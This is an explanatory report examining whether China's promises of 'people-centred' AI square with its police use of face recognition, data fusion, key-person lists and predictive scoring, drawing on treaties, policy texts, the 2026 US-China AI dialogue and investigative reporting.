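# China's "People-Centred" AI Diplomacy and Its AI Surveillance at Home

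## What is the dispute about?

China tells other governments that artificial intelligence should serve people and stay under human control. Its leader, Xi Jinping, repeated this call for people-centred AI in July 2026. Chinese police use AI to recognise faces in camera footage, combine records on residents and identify people they think may cause trouble. Critics of Beijing see a contradiction, and ask why anyone should trust Chinese promises about the gravest dangers of AI. Beijing denies any contradiction. Others think the comparison is irrelevant, because a state can mistreat its own citizens and still keep an agreement with a rival.

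"People-centred" is a stock phrase in Chinese policy on both AI and human rights. It means that development should serve "the people", but the two sides disagree about whether that means individuals or the population as a whole. The difference matters because a camera network that cuts street crime might serve the population while wronging many of the individuals it films.

Mass surveillance means monitoring whole populations without suspecting anyone in particular. Predictive policing means using data to rank people, places or events by expected risk before any offence has occurred. Chinese police keep lists of "key persons" for special monitoring, including former prisoners, drug users, members of certain groups and petitioners (citizens who take complaints to higher authorities).

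These methods went furthest in Xinjiang, a region in China's far north-west. It is the homeland of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of more than eleven million who speak a Turkic language. From 2017 the authorities held Uyghurs and other Muslims, a million or more by common outside estimates, in camps that Beijing called vocational training centres. Police in the region used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines data on residents and flags people for investigation. Beijing describes its policy in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism. Xinjiang is the hardest case in this dispute because the people watched there were largely one ethnic and religious group, which is difficult to reconcile with "serving the people" on either reading of the phrase. The law is also still changing. China's 2026 law on promoting ethnic unity and progress (the Ethnic Unity Law) sets duties on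 language, education, online content and risk reporting.

### Who does what in the party-state

The Chinese Communist Party directs the government so closely that scholars often treat the two as one system of rule, the party-state. Within it, some bodies run the surveillance cameras and others make the diplomatic promises about "people-centred" AI.

The Ministry of Public Security heads the police, so it and the local forces beneath it run most of the surveillance described in this report. The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence service. It spies abroad and also handles political security at home, as Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, explains in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration is a Party organ that oversees online content rules, registers algorithms, runs security assessments and enforces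 labels on synthetic media. It also supervises the standards body behind China's AI safety framework, so the agency that polices political speech online also has a large influence on the country's official thinking about dangerous AI.

China's foreign ministry defends all of this internationally. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the US company Anthropic, called in an essay for slower AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China. The ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

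But the foreign ministry does not run China's AI talks with Washington. They are part of the trade negotiations under Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026). On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested asking the department in charge, as Wallstreetcn reported in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

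Other ministries want to speed up AI adoption. SCSP names the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which are central to a plan to push adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Some researchers and officials worry about the most advanced models, but Lee judges that they have far less institutional influence than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

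This division of labour helps explain the gap between what China says and what it does. A trade negotiator can sincerely want a hotline for AI accidents while a provincial police bureau orders another face-recognition system. Beijing is still responsible, however, because all these bodies answer to the same Party leadership, which could overrule any of them.

### Safety, security and whose control

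The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Depending on context, it can refer to the technical reliability of a system, public safety or the security of the regime. English-speaking readers who see "AI safety" in a translated Chinese document tend to think of technical reliability, but the original may refer to all three.

According to SCSP's summary, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six categories of AI risk in an essay for a journal affiliated with the Cyberspace Administration. The first was political security, where Chen's concern was that hostile forces would use fake audio, fake video and automated accounts to sharpen social divisions. Chen warned that a convincing fabrication about a senior leader could spread fast and trigger unrest. Chen called for stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better risk monitoring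 and more home-grown technology, but did not propose slowing down AI development.

The Cyberspace Administration's latest governance framework also lists two dangers that preoccupy Western researchers, loss of control and the use of AI in biology. But a foreign negotiator who secures a Chinese promise on *anquan* may not know which danger the promise covers.

"Human control" has a similar problem. Lee asks whose control Xi means. A police database that flags residents is literally under human control if an officer decides whom to question. If surveillance contradicts any part of Xi's appeal, it is the "people-centred" part. A government that wants to control AI itself could sincerely promise to keep AI under human control.

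### Catastrophic risk and credible promises

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes very large and possibly irreversible harm. The harm could come from misuse, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon, or from loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Either kind of harm could cross borders, so even Americans who are hostile to the Chinese government want its cooperation. In his essay, Amodei described China as an autocracy and called for keeping it behind in AI, but conceded that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

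A Chinese promise on such matters is credible if others have reason to believe it, either because China gains by keeping it or because China would be caught and punished for breaking it. Neither reason requires good character. A government that cares nothing for human rights may still not want an uncontrollable system on its own territory, which gives it some reason to keep its promise even without enforcement. The second reason depends on detection as much as on punishment, since even a severe penalty will not deter a government that expects to escape notice.

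Verification is how parties to an agreement detect whether the others are breaking it. Outsiders currently have little evidence to work with. SCSP notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. Some critics would go further and make progress in AI talks depend on China's conduct in Xinjiang or elsewhere, an approach diplomats call linkage. This could give China more to lose from repression, but it could also prevent a useful safety agreement.

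### The September 2026 agreement

The dispute took on practical importance in September 2026, when the US and Chinese governments reached some agreement on AI. Trade teams led by He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September and, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, held a first AI dialogue. Xi's state visit followed. Late on 25 September the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The next day Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published China's list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), in which AI was the seventh of eight items.

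The two AI passages are nearly the same in length and meaning. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both in full.

| | US text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
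| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the term in the US text does not refer only to machines cleverer than people. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to adopt the term. The Chinese text does not use it.

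The two governments promised to talk and to set up a line for emergencies. They set no limits on training or releasing models and arranged no inspections. As SCSP points out, neither agreed to slow anything down. Trump had written before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position as well. Afterwards he said he still meant to outpace China. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States was therefore at least as reluctant as China to accept binding limits, and anyone who reads Beijing's caution as a sign of bad faith has to account for that.

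The agreement also leaves basic terms unexplained. Stan observed that the US fact sheet did not define "incident", and Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A model that escapes its developer's servers would presumably qualify, but the two governments might disagree about a large cyberattack carried out with a Chinese open-weight model, or a deepfake that sets off a riot.

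Some people on the Chinese side saw the same gap. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that there had been very little time in September and that negotiators planned to take up concrete matters in November. They would first need to settle what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to serious loss of control. They would then need to agree on which incidents must be reported, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Until they settle those points, neither side would clearly break a promise by staying silent after an accident, so the channel provides little evidence of whether China or the United States keeps its word.

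### Did the November meeting take place?

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised session. The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and AI came up, but neither government appears to have published an account of a dialogue session by early December.

On 10 November, Bessent said in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) went further in its summary of the same remarks, referring to a new Shenzhen dialogue.

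The official Chinese account of the day gives less detail. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to keep the technology under human control, but the article does not mention a session of the dialogue, testing methods or the incident channel. The next day, Bessent announced a different result. According to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That would be a more significant promise than anything in the September texts, if both sides understand it the same way. The Xinhua account includes only Xi's general statement about human control and does not mention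 the military.

In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published by the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, or the deadline may have slipped. A missed date would be weak evidence of bad faith by either side, given how much else was going on. Washington had tightened access to advanced chips that same week, and Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the quarrels over chips and export controls remained unresolved. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

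### Two questions that people run together

The claim that China is hypocritical in its AI diplomacy and the claim that it will cheat need separate evidence, but people often infer the second from the first.

The first question is whether the surveillance contradicts what China has promised. The answer depends on what the promises were, what "the people" and "human control" mean in them, what the police systems do, and whether Chinese law restrains those systems. The second question is how much we can infer from a contradiction, if there is one, about whether China would report a dangerous AI incident or honour a limit on dangerous models. That depends on China's incentives, how similar governments have behaved under earlier agreements, and what outsiders could detect.

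Whether China's conduct at home contradicts its diplomacy does not settle whether foreign governments can trust its commitments. A government might break its word to Uyghurs but keep its word to Washington, because only Washington can punish it. Or Beijing might be consistent, having never meant by "people-centred" what foreign listeners understood. A negotiator would then have to wonder what else in the text means something different in Beijing.

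## What has China promised about people-centred AI and human rights?

China has set out its promises on AI and rights in seven main texts since 2021. One is a treaty that founds an international organisation but does not restrict what its members' police may do at home. The other six are not legally binding: a UN recommendation, three policy papers, a speech by Xi and a domestic human rights plan. The promise that bears most directly on surveillance is in the UN recommendation, the oldest of the seven texts, which China joined but did not lead.

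### The clause on mass surveillance

Paragraph 26 of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) ends with the sentence "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." China and the other member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the text in November 2021. Social scoring means rating people on their conduct and treating them better or worse according to the score.

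The clause has little legal force. Governments are to apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", and UNESCO has no court or inspectors to enforce it. The headline of South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* called it a ban, which is too strong. China was probably not the only government to approve a clause that conflicted with its own practice. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) reports that the 193 member states included several known to use AI for this kind of surveillance.

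Although the Recommendation is weak in law, its meaning is fairly clear, and a government could not easily argue that it concerns only companies. It addresses governments "both as AI actors and as authorities" that write the rules. Its definition of an AI actor includes public bodies and end users, so a police bureau that runs face-recognition software counts as one. It also lists "security and policing" among the fields where AI raises ethical questions.

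The protection also applies to individuals. UNESCO bases it on the equal worth of "each individual human being", whatever that person's ethnic origin, religion or political opinion. So however Beijing interprets "the people", a benefit to the population does not by itself justify wronging one of its members. Any limit on human rights needs a lawful basis and must be reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

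Paragraph 26 also sets tests for AI uses that fall short of mass surveillance. The method has to suit a legitimate aim, must not violate human rights and should rest on "rigorous scientific foundations". A camera search for one murder suspect might pass all three tests, but a program that ranks residents by how likely they are to cause trouble would have difficulty passing the last one unless someone had shown that its predictions were accurate. People should also be told when AI has informed a decision that affects their safety or rights, and be able to ask for the reasons and seek a correction, which few police forces anywhere offer to people on their watch lists.

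The Recommendation's main weakness is that it does not define mass surveillance. A government accused of it could reply that its cameras watch streets and stations, or that it collects data only to fight terrorism. Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official who presented the guidelines, told the South China Morning Post that such technologies "are invasive" and infringe on fundamental freedoms, but she named no country. People could argue about whether an ordinary city camera network counts as mass surveillance, but there is much less doubt about a system that gathers data on every resident of a region and then looks for suspicious ones, since this is what the term normally means.

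### Beijing's own proposals

China's foreign ministry issued a non-binding position paper on the ethics of AI in November 2022. China now relies on the ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which Xi proposed in October 2023. It was still the official line two years later, when *Contribution by China* (2025), the government's submission to a UN commission on science and technology, opened with the initiative's text.

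The Initiative is a list of suggestions to all countries, introduced with the words "we would like to suggest". The first is to "uphold a people-centered approach in developing AI" for the wellbeing of humanity, with two conditions, "ensuring social security" and "respecting the rights and interests of humanity". In the Chinese version, "social security" is *shehui anquan* (社会安全), which means the safety of society, not pensions. "Humanity" is an accurate translation of *renlei* (人类), so neither version of the sentence mentions individuals.

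These two conditions can conflict. Police who want to collect data on people who have done nothing wrong will say it keeps society safe, while those people may say it violates their rights. The Initiative has no rule for resolving such conflicts, whereas UNESCO's Recommendation requires a government to show that the intrusion is necessary and proportionate.

The Initiative is more specific about privacy. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls on governments to "ensure personal privacy and data security" when developing and using AI, and opposes theft, leaks and "other illegal collection and use of personal information". Because of the word "illegal", the second commitment, within China, rules out only what Chinese law already forbids. It would not restrict any data collection that the law allows the police to carry out.

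The clause on discrimination has no such loophole. It calls for avoiding bias based on "ethnicities, beliefs, nationalities, genders, etc." at every stage, from collecting data to using the finished product. It neither mentions police nor exempts them. An outsider could also show that somebody had broken it. Software that sorts faces by ethnic group to alert the police, or a database that treats prayer as a warning sign, would contradict it on any natural reading. This clause is harder to reconcile with ethnic profiling than anything else China itself has written about AI.

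The Initiative opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs and asks for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". A Chinese diplomat might argue that policing is one of those differences. But the Initiative also calls on governments to respond to "domestic and international ethical concerns in a timely manner", so by China's own account, governments should answer foreign concerns about AI systems.

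In July 2025, the World AI Conference in Shanghai and an accompanying high-level meeting jointly issued the next text, the Action Plan. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by describing AI as a possible "international public good for the benefit of mankind". Because a conference issued it, the plan places no legal duty on any state, and this aim is so broad that no police programme could clearly violate it. The conference's more lasting result was Premier Li Qiang's proposal for a new international AI organisation.

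### Xi's speech and the organisation in Shanghai

Xi returned to the subject at the same conference a year later, on 17 July 2026, in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance*: "In China's view, all countries should take a people-centered approach" (Xi, 2026). The Chinese text in People's Daily (2026) uses *yi ren wei ben* (以人为本), the same phrase as the 2023 Initiative, so the wording gives no sign that the policy had changed.

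Xi promised less on rights in the speech than China had in the Initiative. He did not mention human rights or privacy, and he included no clause on discrimination. He called for AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity" and for laws and warning systems to prevent abuse and keep the technology "always under human control". He also asked for measures against losing control of AI, which is a separate issue from how police treat people.

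A leader's public statement can bind a state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that French leaders had bound France by announcing an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests, because their statements showed an intention to be bound. Xi's sentence would be hard to treat as binding, because it gives China's opinion of what every country should do and does not name anything China will do or give up.

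Xi did make some promises that outsiders can check in 2031. Over five years, China is to offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes, build cooperation centres with six regional organisations and give 30 countries access to a weather-warning system. These promises suggest that the speech was mainly about giving developing countries access to AI. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), the foreign leaders who spoke after Xi praised China for helping poorer countries and talked about closing the gap between North and South. For them, people-centred AI mostly means AI that is available to their own people.

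The day before the speech, governments signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. There were 29 signatories that day, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by 9 November Xinhua was reporting 38 founding members.

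This agreement is the only one of the seven texts that can bind China under international law. Xinhua reported that China's legislature approved it on 6 November, and the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify it. It takes effect after three ratifications, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean who reviewed it article by article. After China's ratification, it still needed two more. Once the agreement takes effect, WAICO could open with three members, two of which would make a quorum.

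It contains little on rights. Magliveras lists four purposes in Article 2, including developing AI "with a human-centric approach" and addressing risks while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". Article 3 lists practical functions, such as training, technical standards and a platform that matches countries needing AI with countries that can supply it. It also confines WAICO to the civilian domain. This excludes armies, but most governments count their police as civilian, so countries could presumably still obtain police technology through the platform.

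None of the provisions that Magliveras describes gives individuals rights or lets WAICO examine how a member uses AI at home. China could breach the agreement by refusing to pay its contributions, but probably not by surveilling its own citizens. WAICO has two organs, a decision-making Council and a Secretariat. Any state may apply to join, the agreement sets no criteria for membership, and members can leave with a year's notice. When the first countries signed, Xinhua reported that joining would not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development.

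Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day adopt binding principles, which would take a two-thirds vote if the members could not reach consensus. In theory, those principles could include a rule against mass surveillance, but it is not obvious who would propose one. China is WAICO's host and sponsor, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists Russia, Belarus, Iran and Myanmar as members alongside democracies such as Brazil and South Africa.

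Binding promises about AI and human rights are rare elsewhere too, so China is not alone in preferring loose wording. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that works on human rights, concluded a convention on the subject in 2024. By August 2026, according to Magliveras, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it.

### The human rights plan for 2026–2030

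The texts above are addressed to foreign governments. The *National Human Rights Action Plan of China (2026-2030)* (2026) also gives instructions to officials in China. The State Council Information Office, which handles the government's publicity, compiled it with the foreign ministry and released it in June 2026. The plan makes Party committees and governments "at all levels" responsible for carrying it out. It is a policy plan, not a statute, so it does not give citizens a new claim in court.

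The plan commits China to "a people-centered approach to human rights". Its principles include "well-rounded individual development", but the objectives that follow concern "the people" and their fundamental interests.

Its part on personal information, where a reader would expect limits on surveillance, deals almost entirely with protecting citizens from companies, hackers and other citizens. It warns of "large-scale data leakages", collection "beyond the authorized scope" and "user profiling attacks". It calls for enforcing the two main data laws, making online platforms meet their responsibilities, punishing violations and improving the system under which companies file their large AI models with the authorities. The phrase "beyond the authorized scope" might cover a police officer who looked up a neighbour without permission, but it would not cover a police programme that the government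 itself had authorised.

None of the passages on personal information, detention, ethnic minorities or digital life limits surveillance by the state. The plan comes closest in its part on personal rights, where China's State Council Information Office promises to regulate "residential surveillance, detention, and arrest". Residential surveillance here means a form of confinement, often at home, that Chinese police can impose on a suspect, not monitoring by camera. The plan also promises closer supervision of investigations and more effort to detect torture and illegally gathered evidence. These promises limit the police if officials enforce them, but they protect people whom the police already suspect of a crime, while mass surveillance and predictive policing deal largely with people who are not yet suspects.

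Elsewhere, the plan gives the authorities reasons to watch people more closely. Under the right to life, it promises to prevent extreme violence and to manage social tensions through "source prevention and control, case screening and assessment" and dispute settlement. It does not say that police should use AI for this or keep lists of people. But a police chief who wanted to predict trouble could cite this passage to justify the work as protecting a human right.

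The part of the plan called "Creating a Better Digital and Intelligent Life" is mostly about services. The government plans to use large AI models in administration, build a health data platform covering the whole population and connect the systems that collect public opinion. Some of this may well help people with a sick parent in a remote county, but it also means that the state will hold more data on everyone. The safeguards come only in the last item, where the government promises algorithm registration, transparency management and safety assessment so that AI systems become "fairer, more transparent, and non-discriminatory". The promise makes no exception for state systems, but the plan gives no baseline for judging whether AI systems have become "fairer".

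This part of the plan also promises "unimpeded channels" for people to report problems, make suggestions or file complaints, which is easier to test than the rest. But Chinese police list some petitioners as key persons, and the channels are hardly unimpeded if using them brings police monitoring.

The plan's section on ethnic minorities promises equal participation in government, economic development and respect for minority languages. It also commits the government to "fully implement" the Ethnic Unity Law and to "promote commonalities, respect and accommodate differences". Promoting commonalities conflicts with accommodating differences when a minority wants to remain different, and the plan puts commonality first. The section does not mention police, data or any particular group. A separate section on religion promises to protect "normal religious activities" from "interference and restriction",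 but officials decide which activities are normal, which weakens the promise.

The plan sets numerical targets for other services, including about 175,000 kilometres of new or renovated urban water pipes, tap water for 98 percent of the countryside by 2030 and 100,000 digital skills classes a year for the elderly. The part on personal information has no figures. It could have included the number of police requests for data or the number of officials punished for misusing it, either of which would have let outsiders follow what happened.

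China's State Council Information Office relies on a joint meeting of government bodies, a third-party assessment and news coverage to check results. It does not name the third party or promise to publish the findings. Outside scrutiny comes mainly through the UN. China plans to submit its next reports under several human rights treaties, including the convention against racial discrimination, and to adopt suggestions that are "reasonable and feasible in the Chinese context".

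Those treaties bind China, unlike the plan. The convention against racial discrimination applies to the police whether or not they use AI. The plan's list of reports omits the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary interference with privacy and is the treaty most directly relevant to surveillance. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so it is not fully bound by it.

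### Which promises could surveillance break?

Several of China's promises are testable, meaning that someone could describe an act that would break them, but the best-known one is not.

| Promise | Does it reach the police? | Could surveillance at home contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (2021) | Yes, as users of AI | Yes |
| No bias in AI by ethnicity or belief (2023) | No exemption for them | Yes |
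| No illegal collection of personal data (2023) | No exemption for them | Only where Chinese law forbids the collection |
| Unimpeded channels for complaints (2026) | Yes, if they monitor people who complain | Yes |
| Normal religious activity free from interference (2026) | Yes, if they monitor worship | Yes, but officials define "normal" |
| AI under human control (2023 and 2026) | Not aimed at them | No, if officers make the decisions |
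| People-centred AI, or AI for good (2023 to 2026) | Unclear | Too vague to test |

"People-centred" fails as a standard because Beijing can cite benefits to the population while critics cite harm to individuals, and neither has to concede. "Beneficial" AI and AI "for good" have the same problem, since almost any government believes these terms describe its own policies.

Critics who quote Xi's slogan back at him are therefore citing the promise that Beijing can most easily defend. They would have a stronger case if they cited the UNESCO clause, which explicitly mentions mass surveillance, or the 2023 clause on discrimination, which Beijing wrote itself. China could correctly reply that neither clause is law, but critics usually accuse it of not meaning what it says, rather than of breaking the law.

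## How do Chinese police use AI to watch people and predict trouble?

Chinese police outside Xinjiang also collect data on almost everyone, combine it in large databases and use software that alerts them when people they distrust do something unusual. Yet in 2021 China joined the UN recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance.

Much of the evidence comes from procurement files, public documents in which police bureaus tell suppliers what they want to buy. These files are good evidence of what police want, but weaker evidence that the products work or that officers ever use them.

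### From camera to police visit

In 2011 the government launched Skynet, a national programme to put video cameras in major public gathering places. A magazine of the People's Daily boasted of 20 million cameras in 2017. China publishes no full count, and outside estimates generally run to hundreds of millions, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). The German broadcaster DW reports that a later programme, Sharp Eyes (*Xueliang*), aims to connect the country's separate camera networks.

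Cameras became far more useful to police once software could recognise faces. The software turns a face into a set of numbers and looks for a match among photographs that police already hold. In 2020 a newspaper of the Ministry of Public Security reported that a system in Hangzhou had matched a man in the street to a known fugitive, and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes.

Police also have access to all hotel, flight and train records, and phones reveal their owners' movements. The New York Times' *A Surveillance Net Blankets China's Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers* (2019) reported that one police network in the city of Zhengzhou covered number plates, phone numbers, faces and social media information.

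The next step is to combine these records. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2017) examined police tenders from 2015 to 2017 for a system called the Police Cloud. Weihai, a city in Shandong province, planned to merge 63 types of police data with 115 types from 43 other government departments and industries. The data included patients' names and illnesses, petitioners' names and complaints, and the declared contents of parcels. In Xuzhou, in Jiangsu province, police bought shopping and web-browsing records from companies. National identity numbers link much of this data, so an officer can look up one name and see where that person has slept and travelled.

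Police also use the software to look for relationships between people. Police in Jinan wanted to find anyone who had travelled twice with a "person of concern" or gone to internet cafés with one more than twice. A student who took two trips with such a person could therefore attract police attention without doing anything suspicious.

Police cannot follow everyone, so they concentrate on "key persons". The Ministry of Public Security sorts these people into seven categories: petitioners, people who "undermine stability", people involved in terrorism, major criminals, people involved with drugs, wanted persons, and people with mental health problems who "tend to cause disturbances". "Undermining stability" is vague enough to cover almost anyone the local police dislike. Human Rights Watch found that people had no legal way to learn that they were on a list or to contest it.

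*'An Invisible Cage'* (Mozur, Xiao and Liu, 2022), a New York Times investigation, reviewed hundreds of procurement documents, more than a hundred of which involved lists of key persons. Other systems targeted migrant workers, teenagers without school or a job, ethnic minorities, foreigners and people with HIV. When police in Zhouning, a rural county in Fujian, bought 439 cameras in 2018, they put nine outside the homes of people with mental illness. Some police bureaus also asked for a "red list" of people the system must ignore, which in Guangdong was for government officials.

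Officers then decide what should trigger an alert. The Chinese company Yitu sold software with a fill-in-the-blank menu that let police choose a list of people, a place and a number of visits. They could ask for a warning whenever two people with a history of drug use checked into the same hotel, or four people with a history of protest entered the same park. In Shanghai, software alerted police to homes that used unusual amounts of water and electricity, probably to help them find migrant workers sharing flats.

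A 2015 case, which Human Rights Watch found in a Shandong newspaper, shows how a drug alert can lead to political surveillance. On 17 September, a drug user named Mai checked into a hotel, and the Police Cloud sent officers a text message, apparently because of Mai's drug record. The officers went to the hotel and learned that the authorities had punished Mai's sister for "endangering state security". Because of this, they placed Mai under key-person monitoring.

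Suzanne Scoggins, who studies Chinese policing at Clark University, told Mozur and colleagues that police often give priority to warnings about protests and other political problems. Superiors judge officers partly on how they respond to automated alarms, so officers have a reason to act even on doubtful ones. Zhang Yuqiao, 74, has spent most of his adult life seeking redress for the torture of his parents during the Cultural Revolution. To reach Beijing, he turned off his phone, paid in cash and bought train tickets to false destinations. He said that officers now come to his house whenever he turns his phone off. Ryan and colleagues recount that after the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, police traced protesters who had covered their faces, visited them at home and warned them not to protest again.

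### How much of this is prediction?

Many of the alerts that police call predictive come from rules that an officer could have written on paper. A rule about drug users in hotels, for example, automates a suspicion police already had rather than revealing a new one.

In 2022, police in Tianjin bought software from Hikvision, a large Chinese camera maker, that comes closer to real prediction. According to Mozur and colleagues, it scores petitioners on how likely they are to travel to Beijing, using their past trips, family and social ties, and personal circumstances. Officers can also record a petitioner's temperament, with options such as "paranoid" and "short tempered". The police specified that the score should rise for people who had low social status or had been through a major tragedy. Many people petition because officials mishandled a tragedy, so the event behind their complaint also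 raises their score.

The police planned to train machine-learning models on the data later, so in 2022 the scores apparently still depended on rules that people had chosen. They bought the system four years before China promised "unimpeded channels" for complaints, and may have changed or dropped it since.

Police have publicised some successes. In 2020, software in southern China flagged a marriage as suspicious, and officers concluded that the couple had faked it so that the wife could move to Hong Kong. In northern China, an alert about a man who kept entering a housing compound with different companions led police to a pyramid scheme. Both accounts came from the police or state media, which had no reason to publicise false alarms.

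Even honest record-keeping would not establish how well the software predicts, because when officers stop a petitioner at the station, nobody finds out whether that person would have gone to Beijing. Software that learns from old police reports also tends to predict where police will look for crime, which may not be where most crime happens. Human Rights Watch raises this problem, which researchers know from American cities.

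Since 2022, evidence of growing ambition has been clearer than evidence of growing use. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a wave of patents and proposals from companies and state institutions. In these designs, AI models use street-camera footage, satellite images, noise readings, social media posts and reports from social services to warn police of trouble. Some designs treat long unemployment, homelessness or staying at home for more than seven days as a sign of danger, according to AsiaNews (2026). A university in Chongqing has developed a system for government offices that uses microphones and cameras to detect petitioners in an intense emotional state. It is unclear how many of these designs will be used.

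Leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells censorship technology, concern a tool for identifying people who might become political risks. The tool was still in development, according to OODA Loop's *China Explores AI To Predict Potential Dissenters, Leaked Documents Show*. The evidence is firmer in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing, where a researcher known as NetAskari found a test version of a tracking system for the local police. DW reported that it contained real data, but because it was a test version, officers may not have relied on it.

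### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose police use very accurate software to screen 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are real threats. The software flags 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 99 real threats and 9,999 of the other 999,900 people. Officers receive 10,098 names, and fewer than one in a hundred belongs to a real threat.

This happens even with good software, because real threats are rare. For half the names to be real threats, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, and about 100 innocent people would still be under suspicion.

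Police can reduce the share of false alarms by screening fewer people. Suppose they have a list of 10,000 key persons that includes 80 of the 100 threats. The same software would flag about 79 threats and 99 innocent people, so 44% of those flagged would be real threats. This gives police a practical reason to keep lists, but a list padded with petitioners and people with mental illness might include few real threats, and the same innocent people would be flagged repeatedly.

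These numbers are invented, and outsiders do not know the real error rates. The real data may also be worse than in the example. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, argues that frightened people hide what they think, so software trained on their behaviour learns from evasive and censored signals. The software fails the UN recommendation's scientific test unless the police know how often it flags the wrong person.

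The arithmetic also assumes that the police are right about what counts as a "threat". If the software predicts that a bereaved parent will take a complaint to Beijing and the parent does, the prediction is statistically correct, even though the parent has done nothing wrong.

### Language models in police stations, courts and prisons

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read and summarise text far faster than officers can. The fullest survey of their use in Chinese criminal justice is the ASPI study, published in December 2025. Readers may reasonably expect a critical slant, because the Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for the study, and ASPI exists to advise the Australian government on strategy and defence. However, the study's chapter on criminal justice draws heavily on Chinese state media, police announcements, procurement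 files and official social media posts, which are unlikely to make the authorities look worse than they are.

Those Chinese sources may exaggerate, which is a bigger problem. Ryan and colleagues did not examine the claims in detail, and they warn that some of the claimed capabilities may be marketing or propaganda. The systems they describe are also at different stages.

| Place | What the system is for | Stage |
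|---|---|---|
| Weiyuan County police, Gansu | Analysing suspects' movements and vehicles on a platform that includes DeepSeek | Police announced it in February 2025 |
| Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai | Raising an alarm when cameras detect a crowd | Town ordered it in 2023 |
| Shanghai prosecutors | Checking evidence and rating how dangerous a suspect is | In use since 2019 |
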